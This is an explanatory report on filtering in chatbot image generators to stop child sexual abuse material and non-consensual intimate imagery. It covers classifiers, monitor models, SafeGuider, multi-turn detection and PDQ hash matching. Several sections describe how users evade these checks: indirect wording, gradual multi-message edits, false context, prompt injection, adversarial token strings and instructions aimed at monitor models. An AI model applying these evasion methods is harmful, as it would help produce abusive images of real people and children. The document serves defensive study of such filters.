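# Filtering the prompts and outputs of language models to prevent sexual and abusive images

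## How a chatbot makes an image, and where it can be stopped

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description or alters a picture that someone supplies. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok now include one, so anyone can type a request in ordinary language, attach a photograph and receive a realistic image a minute or two later. Most requests are harmless, but some users ask for sexual pictures of children, or of real people who never agreed to them. The companies that run the chatbots try to stop these requests with filters, which are automatic checks that can block a request before the program makes an image or withhold the image afterwards.

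People used manipulated images for sexual abuse before chatbots existed. Deepfakes are fabricated videos or pictures of real people, and *“Unwilling Avatars” revisited* (Rochman, 2025), a paper for the Family Online Safety Institute, cites research from 2023 that found sexually explicit content in up to 98% of deepfake videos online. The figure does not measure abuse directly, since some of the people in those videos presumably consented. Making such fakes now takes little skill. Nudification apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear undressed, require no photo-editing knowledge, and some charge as little as $0.31 per image. A general chatbot that edits photographs can do much the same unless something stops it.

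### The path of a request

A prompt is the text a user sends, often with an uploaded image. In a chatbot, it goes first to the language model, the part of the system that reads and writes text. According to the developer documentation from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the language model determines whether to produce an image and, if so, whether to draw a new one or edit an existing one. It then rewrites the user's words. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, which leaves unclear which animal wears the scarf. The rewritten prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds a heartwarming style that the user didn't mention. The image model then draws the picture from the rewritten prompt.

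Safety checks on the user's text and on the rewritten text can give different results, because the rewriting may make a vague request explicit or an offensive one bland.

The finished picture goes back into the conversation, where the user can ask for changes. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide to the same tools, includes a follow-up message that asks only for a more realistic version of the picture of the cat and the otter, without naming either animal. A person or a filter would need to see the previous turn to judge that message.

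Image models differ in how closely they are tied to the language model. DALL·E, an earlier OpenAI generator, was a separate diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into a picture. The generator that followed in March 2025 is an autoregressive model embedded in ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025). It builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. OpenAI expected the new design to bring new capabilities and, with them, new risks.

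A developer can also skip the chatbot. One of the two routes that OpenAI offers sends the prompt straight to the image model. No chat model can decline a request on that route, so the filters have to block prohibited requests and images.

### Where a request can be stopped

The language model itself can stop a request first, because developers train it to refuse some requests. It can also respond without refusing outright. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a public account of that product's safety measures, describes a mode in which the model has learned to turn a harmful request into a safe picture. The model can consider the whole conversation when deciding whether to refuse, but this safeguard depends on the same model that the user is trying to persuade.

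An input filter is a separate check on the prompt, and it can stop a request before any drawing begins. For text, the check may be a simple classifier or a monitor model, which is a language model that receives a written policy and judges whether a request breaks it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company runs a policy check of this sort before a request reaches the image model, and then a monitor that reads all the text and images going in. (The company's index of such documents, OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, already lists a card for version 2.6.)

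Uploaded photographs need their own input filter. Some are illegal in themselves, and a filter can recognise known ones by hash matching, which compares a compact fingerprint of the picture with fingerprints of illegal images on file. Far more often, the photograph and the prompt are each ordinary but harmful in combination, so a system that examines them separately may miss the problem. The Images 2.5 card lists a joint analysis of pictures and prompts, aimed at malicious edits.

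An output filter examines the finished picture and can withhold it. Unlike the earlier checks, it can catch an abusive image even when the request sounded innocent, because it examines what the system actually drew. But it runs only after the service has done the computation to make the picture, and some products show users a picture before it is finished. OpenAI documents a tool that can send a user up to three partial versions while it is still drawing, and a service that offers this also needs a check that works on unfinished images.

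When a filter blocks an image, OpenAI can tell developers who build on its models whether the block came at the input or the output stage, along with a broad category such as "sexual" or "violence", but it withholds the internal labels and scores. It also advises developers to keep the message to the end user generic. As a result, honest users probably learn little about what went wrong, and dishonest users learn equally little about how to try again. Developers can also choose between standard and less restrictive filtering.

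The last chance to intervene comes after a request, when the company reviews the user's account. OpenAI states in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that it bans any user who tries to generate or upload child sexual abuse material and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. Its investigators also look for banned users who return under new accounts. When someone uses the model through another company's app, OpenAI may not know who they are. Its guide for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, therefore recommends that each app send a stable, anonymised identifier for every user, so that one person's repeated attempts can be linked. Account review can reveal patterns that checks on single requests miss, but it cannot take back an image the user has already received.

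OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* mentions an invisible mark and metadata. Watermarks and labels like these help people identify an image after it is made but do not prevent anyone from making it.

NCMEC observed in its 2025 briefing *Prevention in Generative AI Services* that not every service had these measures and that no law then required them.

### The kinds of picture at stake

Sexual pictures of adults are lawful in many places when the people in them are fictional or have consented. A company may still exclude such pictures, but that is a decision about what kind of service it wants to run. Rochman leaves this material aside for the same reason and takes no position on the ethics of pornography.

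Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is a sexual or intimate picture of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. It may look exactly like a lawful picture, because the lack of consent is what makes it abusive. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a federal law against publishing such images, defines consent as "an affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" by someone free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation or coercion. Under that definition, a woman who posts a holiday photograph has not authorised anyone to make a sexual image from it. The Act also makes lack of consent part of the offence of publishing a "digital forgery" of an adult, meaning a fake intimate picture that passes for real.

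Other pictures sexualise a real person without showing nudity, through clothing, pose or framing, as many did in the scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Whether these are abusive also depends on consent, but they are harder to catch. A detector trained to find nudity will miss them, and a legal definition of intimate imagery may not cover them. The right decision depends mostly on context, which the request may not show. A dancer who wants a poster of herself in costume could submit the same request as a stranger who wants that poster of her.

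Consent matters most when judging sexual images of adults, but a filter cannot detect it, because neither a sentence nor a photograph shows whether the person agreed. The "sexual" category in OpenAI's general moderation tool for developers covers content meant to arouse sexual excitement, with an exception for sex education and wellness. Its definition does not mention consent. A company can respond by refusing every sexual edit of a real person's photograph. This would block some people who had permission, but that seems a small drawback.

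A child cannot consent, so consent is irrelevant to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and no artistic or fictional purpose makes it acceptable. OpenAI's rules ban such material whether or not AI produced any part of it. NCMEC describes two ways in which offenders use image generators. They describe the picture in words, or they alter an ordinary photograph of a real child, who may not know that the altered picture exists. A picture generated from a description may not show a real child, and because an invented figure has no actual age, a filter can judge only how old it looks.

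NCMEC received about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. The rise overstates the growth in abuse by an unknown amount, because more AI companies had begun to report and their reports came to include written prompts and uploads as well as finished images.

According to NCMEC's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*, some intimate pictures of minors did not meet the American legal definition of CSAM, and the new Act makes it a crime to publish them in order to humiliate or harass the child, or for sexual gratification. A filter that copied the older definition exactly would have let those pictures through.

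### What it means to manipulate the system

Users can manipulate an image generator with an adversarial prompt, a request worded or arranged so that harmful content gets past checks that would stop a plain version of it. They don't need access to the software's inner workings, only the ability to send messages and files as usual. The methods fall into a few general types, each of which targets a different part of the defence.

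Indirect wording describes a harmful image without the terms that a filter has learned to associate with harm. It works best against filters that check words and is much less effective against output filters, which check the image itself.

A user can also pursue a harmful aim over several messages, each of them acceptable on its own. Editing by conversation makes this easy to attempt, because the user starts each round from the last picture and asks for only a small change. A filter that checks only the latest message will miss where the changes are leading. Checking the whole conversation is more likely to catch this, but it requires processing far more text.

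A user who supplies a misleading context makes the request openly but gives a false reason for granting it, such as a fictional scenario, a lie about someone's age or permission, or an invented professional purpose. OpenAI reports that some users have tried to draw its model into fictional sexual role-play or into writing stories that sexualise minors, and that some uploaded real abuse material as part of the fiction. Checks that weigh a user's intent are the most vulnerable to this because they rely on judgement. An image classifier that receives only the picture gives it the same score whatever the user claims.

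Instructions can also reach the language model through the documents and web pages it reads or, in some chatbots, through stored notes from earlier conversations. The model may follow these instructions as though the user had typed them, a problem that security researchers call prompt injection. The user may have planted the instructions or may know nothing about them. Either way, a filter that checks only the typed message will miss them.

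### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

Many filters use a classifier, a model that gives an input a score for belonging to a category such as "sexual". OpenAI's moderation tool returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category, and a higher score means greater confidence. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system stops the request. Every threshold produces some mixture of misses, where harmful content gets through, and wrongful blocks, where the filter stops acceptable content.

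Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter blocks 18 of the harmful requests and misses 2, but it also blocks 49 of the 980 acceptable ones. If the company raises the threshold to 0.8, wrongful blocks fall to 10 and misses rise to 6. The classifier itself has not improved, and the company has only traded one kind of error for the other. When harmful requests are rare, a fairly accurate filter can still be wrong about most of the requests it blocks. At the 0.5 threshold, 49 of the 67 blocked requests are acceptable, even though the filter correctly allows 95% of acceptable requests.

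The threshold should depend on how serious the harm is. Missing a picture of child abuse is so grave that a company should accept many wrongful blocks to avoid it. The case for accepting them is much weaker when the worst outcome is a lawful nude of an invented adult.

OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions. A model's refusal may be flagged because it discusses the harmful subject, and an upgrade to the classifier can shift the scores enough that developers need to reset their thresholds. A low score can also mislead. The category for sexual content involving minors covers only text, so an image sent without text scores 0 because the tool has not checked it for such content. OpenAI directs developers to specialised detectors for these images.

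Some categories are also harder to detect than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports scores that summarise the tool's performance across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. On text, the tool scores 0.950 for sexual content and 0.872 for sexual content involving minors. The tests date from September 2024 and include no figure for images.

Testers normally attack their own system and record how often it fails. But OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that in the United States it is illegal to run such a test with child abuse material, even simulated material.

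## Checking the written request

### Word lists

The simplest text filter is a word list. A developer lists forbidden words and phrases, and the program blocks any request that contains one. The filter costs almost nothing to run and causes no noticeable delay. Anyone can see why it blocked a request, and a company can add a new slang term within minutes.

Word lists fail because the same word can be harmless in one request and harmful in another. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a study of filters for image generators, gives two examples of acceptable requests that contain suspicious words. One describes bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones", and the other a medical training exercise about gunshot wounds. A list with "nude" and "gunshot" on it would block both. If the program also matches parts of words, it may refuse a request for a picture of a village in Sussex because the name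 contains "sex".

A word list can also miss harmful requests, which is more serious than blocking ordinary ones. A user can describe an undressed person without using any word on the list. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, lists other common ways to disguise a request, such as switching to another language or presenting it as part of a script. A developer can keep adding words, but those not yet on the list, such as "bare" or "bed", are so common that each one blocks far more ordinary requests than harmful ones.

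### Classifiers on embeddings

A classifier scores the request as a whole, so it can respond to how the words combine. First, a neural network called a text encoder turns the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The simplest classifier then computes

score = σ(w·e + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here e is the embedding, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·e multiplies each number in the embedding by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Developers collect requests that people have labelled as sexual or acceptable, and a training program adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

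Suppose an embedding has only three numbers and training has produced w = (4, −3, 1) and b = −1. A sexual request that contains no explicit words has the embedding (0.8, 0.1, 0.3). The total is 3.2 − 0.3 + 0.3 − 1 = 2.2, which gives a score of 0.90. The request for bridesmaid dresses has the embedding (0.3, 0.7, 0.2), a total of −1.7 and a score of 0.15. A request for a picture of a life-drawing class has the embedding (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), a total of 0.3 and a score of 0.57. The filter blocks the first and third requests at a threshold of 0.5, but only the first at 0.7.

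Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and usually no single number stands for something as clear as nudity. Many filters also use several layers of calculation to turn the embedding into a score, which lets them separate groups of requests that a single weighted sum cannot. The filter in *InGuard* (2026) averages the embeddings of all the words in a request and passes the result through a small network with three outputs, for pornography, gore and protected intellectual property. Each output is a risk level, so the system can block a request at one level and alter it at another.

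*InGuard* and *SafeGuider* both use the embedding that the image model's own text encoder produces. This saves computation and gives them a better chance of catching some adversarial prompts. These prompts are strings of odd symbols and word fragments that look like nonsense to a person or an ordinary text filter, but the encoder gives them an embedding close to that of a sexual description, so the model draws a sexual image.

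A classifier can still learn crude associations from its training examples. *RELIANCE* (2026), a study of reproductive health information on social media, found that OpenAI's moderation model flagged a question about how much kicking a pregnant woman should feel as violence. BlueDot Impact cites a study in which the Perspective API, another widely used classifier, was much more likely to rate a text as toxic when it was in German.

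### Monitor models

A monitor model can apply a rule it wasn't trained on because it reads the policy along with each request, and often the conversation so far. In October 2025 OpenAI released two text-only monitor models called gpt-oss-safeguard, one with about 20 billion parameters and one with about 120 billion. They write out their reasoning before they label a request, which helps a developer see why a label was wrong, although OpenAI warns that the reasoning may include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

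The main advantage of a monitor model that reads a written policy is that it is easy to update. If a company decides to stop making swimwear pictures of real people, it can add a sentence to the policy, whereas a fixed classifier would need new labelled examples and more training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the policy-reading approach for nuanced subjects, for risks with few labelled examples, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed.

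The quality of the verdicts then depends on how well the policy is written. gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, so *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a rival filter, had to write one before testing it. The wording of instructions also affects general language models. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of 33 filtering systems, gave such models either a one-line instruction to label requests as harmful or harmless, or a longer one. The longer instruction raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered that of GPT-5.2 from 93.9% to 86.1%. A developer therefore has to test the wording again after switching models.

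OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that applied several policies to each text at once and gave a model credit only if it answered correctly under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, and an internal OpenAI monitor 52.2%. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a company with plenty of data on one well-defined risk may be better off training its own classifier.

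Monitors are also slower. Waibl and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard-8B, a Qwen model trained specifically to label unsafe text, took an average of 0.19 seconds per request. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model took 0.51 seconds, and GPT-5.2, a general model used as a monitor, took 1.04 seconds. Checking all 1,400 test requests cost $0.11 with gpt-oss-safeguard and $0.69 with GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's moderation model is free. Cost depends heavily on how the operator runs the model. Processing requests in batches cut the cost of Qwen3Guard from $0.18 to less than one cent.

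An extra second of delay matters less for images than for chat, because users already expect to wait for an image. The extra computation still adds up over millions of requests. OpenAI reduces it by using smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal monitor examines. Sometimes it also runs the monitor in the background and intervenes afterwards, which is a poor choice for images if the user can save the picture before the monitor finishes.

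Waibl and colleagues found that small specialised filters did as well as the best general models on plain requests, but the two differed when requests were disguised, for example with role-play or strange formatting. Detectors built to spot such disguises tended to react to the disguise itself. The typical detector wrongly flagged 50.4% of harmless requests that used such disguises, compared with 14.2% for general language models. Newer general models mostly made fewer of these false alarms but did not catch more attacks.

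A user can also put instructions to the monitor in the text it checks, and the monitor may follow them. A fixed classifier cannot follow instructions, although clever wording can still lower the score it returns. When OpenAI tested whether a user could make gpt-oss-safeguard output a forbidden phrase, the larger model resisted 72.8% of attempts and the smaller one 51.2%. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, which is not how it intends people to use these models, so the rates may not carry over to filtering.

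### Refusal and rewriting

A chatbot can also refuse a request itself, without a separate filter. Developers show the language model examples of requests it should decline and use people's ratings of its answers to reinforce the right behaviour. Refusal adds little computation, because the model has to process the request anyway. However, there is no score to inspect or threshold to adjust, so a company that wants the model to refuse more or less often has to change its instructions or its training.

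Refusals also become less reliable as conversations become more realistic. OpenAI tested how gpt-oss-20b, the general model from which it built the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, handles requests for sexual content involving minors. On the standard safety test, 97.1% of its answers were safe, compared with 86.6% on a harder set of longer conversations that resemble real use. The larger gpt-oss-120b went from 100% to 96.7%. These models produce text, not images, and the second set is harder in other ways besides length, but the results still suggest that a company should not rely on refusal alone to prevent sexual content involving minors.

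The system can also change the request. Chatbots already rewrite users' words to get better pictures, and the same step can remove a sexual element. For example, "a naked man reading in a library" could become "a man reading in a library". Users who worded their request carelessly still get something useful, and those testing the limits learn less about what triggered the filter.

Rewriting a prompt suits mild cases best. If a user asks for a sexual picture of a classmate, a clothed picture of the same classmate could still be used to harass them. Requests that sexualise children have no legitimate purpose, so the sensible response is to block them and report the user. The risk levels in *InGuard* allow for this distinction because they determine whether the system blocks a prompt or makes it safer before generating an image. The system does not block a prompt that raises only an intellectual-property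 concern.

### SafeGuider

SafeGuider combines a classifier with rewriting. Qi and colleagues developed it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight image model released without built-in safety measures. The model's text encoder splits a request into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adds a marker at the end. The researchers examined the encoder's attention, which determines how much each token's representation draws on the others. In every request from two test collections, the end marker drew on the rest of the request more than any other token did. Its embedding, a list of 768 numbers, therefore works as a summary of the whole request.

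The summaries of harmful and harmless requests differed. Qi and colleagues measured the distance between groups of prompts, where 0 means that two groups are distributed alike. Prompts with inserted symbols were 0.993 from ordinary ones. Prompts that replaced explicit terms with innocent-sounding ones were closer, at 0.496, probably because they still read like normal language. This suggests that reworded requests are harder to catch.

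In the first step, a small three-layer network reads the end marker's embedding and returns a safety score. The researchers built a collection of 9,275 harmless image captions, 8,585 reworded harmful prompts and 2,000 prompts with inserted symbols, and used about 80% of it for training. The training procedure averages the errors on harmless and harmful examples separately, so the larger group does not dominate. A request that scores above 0.5 goes straight to the image model. (High scores mean safety here, the reverse of most filters.)

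The second step alters the requests that fail. The program removes each token in turn, recalculates the safety score and ranks the tokens by how much each one lowers it. It then tries different combinations of deletions and keeps the six most promising at each stage, a method called beam search. It looks for a version with a safety score of at least 0.8 whose embedding has a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. The image model then generates the image from that version.

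Qi and colleagues compared SafeGuider with ten other defences. The table shows the text filters' results on three collections of sexual prompts that SafeGuider was not trained on. I2P contains prompts from online communities, written without explicit terms. The SneakyPrompt prompts replace sensitive words with substitutes, and the P4D prompts contain inserted tokens. The last column gives the share of ordinary photo captions from the COCO collection that each filter wrongly flagged.

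| Filter | Missed, I2P | Missed, SneakyPrompt | Missed, P4D | Ordinary captions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.00% | 33.00% | 70.18% | 1.00% |
| Microsoft Azure | 82.00% | 19.00% | 35.32% | 0.15% |
| AWS Comprehend | 85.00% | 24.00% | 63.00% | 1.25% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25.00% | 6.67% | 14.68% | 35.13% |
| GuardT2I | 25.46% | 6.50% | 11.01% | 47.66% |
| SafeGuider | 5.48% | 2.78% | 0.46% | 0.15% |

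The commercial filters rarely flagged harmless prompts but let most of the I2P prompts through. The two open-source filters, NSFW Text Classifier and GuardT2I, caught more but flagged a third to a half of the harmless captions, too many for a public service. On a second collection of harmless captions, GuardT2I flagged 72.83% and SafeGuider flagged 0.70%. SafeGuider missed at most 5.48% of the harmful prompts in any test.

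Some of the other defences change the image model itself so that it produces less sexual content. Qi and colleagues judged these by the resulting pictures and found nudity for 14% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the method and the prompt collection.

SafeGuider does outperform the commercial filters, but probably by less than the table suggests. The study counts every I2P prompt that gets past a text filter as a miss, even if it would not have produced a sexual image. Without SafeGuider, only 60.26% and 64.55% of the same prompts produced detectable nudity in two newer image models. The commercial filters are also general moderation products, not designed specifically for image prompts, whereas SafeGuider was trained on thousands of prompts of roughly the kind used in the tests.

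The researchers also tested SafeGuider against attackers who know exactly how it works. When they optimised prompts both to evade the filter and to produce sexual images, the highest success rate was 1.84%. When they optimised only for evasion, 7.34% of prompts got past the filter, but most of those no longer produced anything harmful, because removing the signs of sexual meaning from the embedding tends to remove it from the picture too. That is a strong result, although the same people built the defence and ran the attacks.

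The rewriting step is less convincing. With rewriting, a nudity detector found 83.33% less exposed nudity in pictures made from the I2P prompts than in those from the unprotected model, so about a sixth remained. Blocking the flagged prompts would have let only 5.48% of the prompts reach the image model. Rewriting gives more users a picture but leaves more nudity in the results, so a service that handles photographs of real people should probably block flagged prompts instead.

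SafeGuider added about 11.87 seconds to the 65 seconds needed to generate an image. Most of the extra time went to searching for a safe version of the request, so a service that only wants to block requests could run only the first step and add much less delay. SafeGuider also worked on two newer models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Flux.1, although the researchers had to retrain the classifier for one of Flux's text encoders. They did not test it on a chatbot with a built-in image generator or on requests that include a photograph.

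### How accurate current text filters are on sexual requests

OpenAI's moderation model did poorly on the I2P prompts, despite the score of 0.950 that OpenAI reports for sexual text. That score covers every threshold, whereas the miss rates of Qi and colleagues describe the filter at one setting. OpenAI also tested on different text, from public datasets that include tweets, forum posts and Reddit comments with rough labels for erotic content. Erotic comments on Reddit may be easier to detect because their writers have little reason to hide what they mean.

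In a more recent comparison, from June 2026, Waibl and colleagues tested 24 systems on written requests, with 100 requests for each type of harm and 300 harmless ones. The table below covers five of the systems. Llama Guard 4 is the latest of Meta's Llama Guard safety models, and ShieldGemma is a small open-weight safety model.

| System | Caught, sexual content | Caught, harm to minors | Harmless requests flagged |
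|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (strict) | 100% | 99% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 80.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 80% | 87.2% | 2.0% |
| OpenAI moderation model | 68% | 95% | 2.3% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 4% | 14% | 0.0% |

The test had only 100 requests per category, so OpenAI's true detection rate on sexual content could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 76%. Some of the misses may also reflect differences between OpenAI's rules and the test's rather than poor detection. One of the sexual requests asks how to avoid being recognised at an orgy, which is lawful for adults and isn't meant to arouse anyone, so it may fall outside OpenAI's category. That would help explain why the same model did much better on harm to minors, where there is less disagreement about what counts.

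Qwen3Guard's perfect score depends on its strict mode, which treats content it labels "controversial" as harmful. In the looser mode, its detection rate across all types of harm falls from 94.9% to 82.3%. The strict mode flagged none of the 300 harmless requests, but Waibl and colleagues deliberately excluded borderline cases. Borderline requests, such as one for a classical nude or a breastfeeding poster, would be a harder test.

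Other benchmarks rank the filters differently. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares a new model, LLaDA-Guard, with existing ones using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. LLaDA-Guard scored 84.91, just ahead of WildGuard at 84.83, while Qwen3Guard scored 82.75 and Llama Guard 4 scored 75.80. On a separate test of how often filters reject acceptable requests, Llama Guard 4 was 93.21% accurate, better than Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. Its lower detection rate is partly a trade-off for fewer wrongful blocks. None of these figures is specific to sexual content.

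OpenAI's published results for gpt-oss-safeguard as a classifier have no breakdown by category either. Its figures for sexual content measure how the model behaves as a chatbot, not how well it classifies. All the systems in the table above were tested on written questions to a chatbot rather than requests for pictures, so a company will have to run its own tests to learn how well one of them works in an image generator.

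### Requests spread over several messages

All these tests used single requests, but a conversation with a chatbot can last for dozens of messages. When a user works towards a sexual picture through a series of small edits, some messages, such as "a bit more like the last one", mean almost nothing on their own. The embedding of that message lies close to those of thousands of ordinary editing requests, so a filter that reads it alone cannot distinguish it from them, whatever the filter's weights or threshold.

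*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) describes this problem in a related setting, where users ask an image generator for a series of pictures that together tell a hateful story. Checking each prompt or picture separately was not enough. A monitor that followed the whole conversation caught most of these attempts with very few false alarms, both for written prompts and when users supplied their own pictures. The study covered hateful content, not sexual content, but the difficulty has the same cause. The paper also warns that image models that follow instructions more faithfully may be better at producing such a series.

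If a monitor rereads the whole conversation each time the user writes, the computation required grows faster than the conversation itself. At 200 tokens per message, the monitor would have processed 42,000 tokens after 20 messages, compared with 4,000 if it had read each message once. Storing intermediate results avoids some of this repetition. Pictures add to the load, since a full check would have to include them as well as the text.

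A design that needs less computation processes each message once and keeps a short summary of it. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of this kind, built at the security company Zscaler. A small second component looks for patterns across the summaries, such as gradual escalation or a change of role, and returns to the detailed text only when necessary. On 14,038 conversations, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.9394 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the other systems tested, and the detector raised half as many false alarms. Zscaler sells security products and designed the detector, so independent tests would be useful. Waibl and colleagues did not include attacks over several messages in their comparison.

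Longer memory could also lead to unfair blocks. If someone asks a chatbot about contraception and later requests a picture of a couple on a beach, a conversation monitor may rate the request as more suspicious than a filter that checks only the last message would. The monitor's memory normally ends with the conversation, so a user can save a picture and continue from it in a new chat. Unless the service links activity across the account, the filter then has to judge the next request without the history.

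## Checking uploaded photographs and requests to alter them

When a user asks for a picture in words alone, the words have to describe everything that matters, so a text filter has a fair chance of spotting a harmful request. When the user uploads a photograph, the message only needs to describe the change. A clothing shop might upload a picture of a mannequin and ask to see it in swimwear, and a student might send the same message with a picture of a classmate. Both photographs are ordinary, but the student is asking for a sexualised picture of a real person who knows nothing about it.

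### Judging the photograph and the instruction together

Suppose a text filter scores the swimwear message 0.3, an image filter scores the classmate's photograph 0.05, and each blocks anything above 0.5. Both filters let the student's request through. The company could lower the text threshold to 0.25, but that would block the shop's request as well. Lowering the image threshold is worse, because a filter that blocks ordinary photographs of clothed people will block almost every portrait.

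A joint check looks at the photograph and the message together. For example, a company can send the photograph, the instruction and the written policy in a single request to a monitor model that can read images. The monitor can apply a rule such as "do not put real people in swimwear", which depends on both the photograph and the instruction. As with written requests, it also needs the earlier messages, along with every other picture the user has attached. A classifier trained on labelled pairs of photographs and instructions would probably run faster, but the company would need examples of a great many combinations, and collecting realistic harmful ones would itself involve pictures of real people.

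The newest image editors make these checks more important. In early tests, Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found that the updated version preserved the likeness of people and pets much better than its predecessor. This helps someone restoring a family portrait, but it also makes the victim of an abusive edit easier to recognise. Users can now give part of an instruction by drawing a sketch or marking the area they want to change, which a text filter cannot read. Many of the pictures in the Grok scandal began as ordinary photographs that users asked the chatbot to alter.

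### Recognising known abuse images

Some uploads are illegal whatever the user asks for. The standard way to recognise them is hash matching, which needs a fingerprint that survives small changes to the file, because people often resize pictures or save them in another format. A perceptual hash is designed to stay nearly the same when the picture looks nearly the same. Cryptographic hashes, which computers use to check that two files are identical, don't work for this because changing one pixel produces a completely different hash.

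PDQ is a widely used perceptual hash from Facebook, now Meta. The company announced its open-source release in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). The program shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels, converts it to shades of grey, and smooths and reduces it to a grid of 64 by 64 values. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a sum of broad and fine wave patterns, and keeps only 256 numbers that describe the broad ones. Each number above the median becomes a 1 and the rest become 0s, giving a 256-bit hash.

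To compare two pictures, the program counts the bits that differ between their hashes, a total called the Hamming distance. Meta recommends treating two pictures as a match when 31 or fewer of the 256 bits differ, according to pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), the documentation for an independent version of the software.

*Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a smaller example. It divides a picture into 25 squares and assigns each square a 1 if it is brighter than average and a 0 if it is darker. The first row of the table below is Ofcom's hash, and the other two are invented for comparison. PDQ's threshold is about 12% of its bits, which corresponds to 3 bits out of 25.

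| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known picture | 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011 | – | – |
| Copy with a small caption | 01000 01010 01010 01101 11010 | 2 | Yes |
| Unrelated picture | 10011 01100 10010 11001 01101 | 14 | No |

The hashes of two unrelated pictures should differ in about half their bits, which is 128 for PDQ. If each bit were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would be 8, and a distance of 31 would lie about 12 standard deviations below the average. Accidental matches would then almost never happen, even if a service compared every upload with millions of hashes. But real pictures are less random than coin tosses, and Ofcom reproduces two unrelated, unaltered photographs that have the same hash under Apple's NeuralHash. Pictures with few features, such as a plain wall, are especially likely to match by accident, so PDQ gives each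 picture a quality score from 0 to 100. Meta recommends discarding hashes that score 49 or less.

Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested PDQ on 225,887 abuse images from ten Australian police investigations. They altered each image in several ways and counted how many copies still matched the original at a threshold of 30 bits. PDQ matched 99.96% of copies when only the file format changed, and it also did well on moderately reduced copies and copies with added text. It was much weaker when a change affected more of the visible picture, and in one such test it missed just over half the copies. On a laptop, PDQ hashed most files in about 0.08 seconds, which is negligible compared with the time a service takes to generate an image.

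The software can also produce eight hashes for each picture, covering its rotated and mirrored forms. This helps with some harder cases, but Dalins and colleagues found that they would need a threshold of nearly 60 bits to benefit much. A threshold that loose would produce many more false matches, and checking the extra hashes would also slow the search. McKeown and Buchanan, who later tested PDQ and other perceptual hashes on a million images, noted that such tools have had little public evaluation.

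### Who keeps the lists

A company needs a list of hashes to compare its uploads with. It cannot lawfully collect abuse images for this purpose, so it relies on specialist organisations that can confirm what a picture shows and share only its hash. Ofcom gives the sizes of the main lists around 2021. NCMEC's had more than five million hashes, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, had more than a million. Thorn, an American non-profit that develops child-protection software, reportedly had more than 32 million in its commercial product, Safer. The lists have probably grown since. OpenAI now directs developers to a separate NCMEC list of AI-generated abuse material and to an IWF matching service for small businesses.

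Connecting to a hash list takes some engineering but no research. ROOST's *Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA)*, a guide from a non-profit that promotes open safety tools, explains how a company can use Meta's matching software with its own review system. Once NCMEC has given the company credentials, the software fetches updated hashes every five minutes by default. The company can then write a rule that sends any matching picture to staff who handle reports to NCMEC.

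Companies cannot look at the pictures behind a hash list, so they have to accept most of its entries without checking them. If someone adds a harmless picture by mistake, the company may find out only when it blocks an innocent user. Ofcom points out that nobody knows how to convert a list from one hash function to another, so a company that wants to switch may have to start again unless someone has kept the original pictures. The hashes also need protection, because researchers have shown that they can sometimes reconstruct a rough likeness of a picture from its hash.

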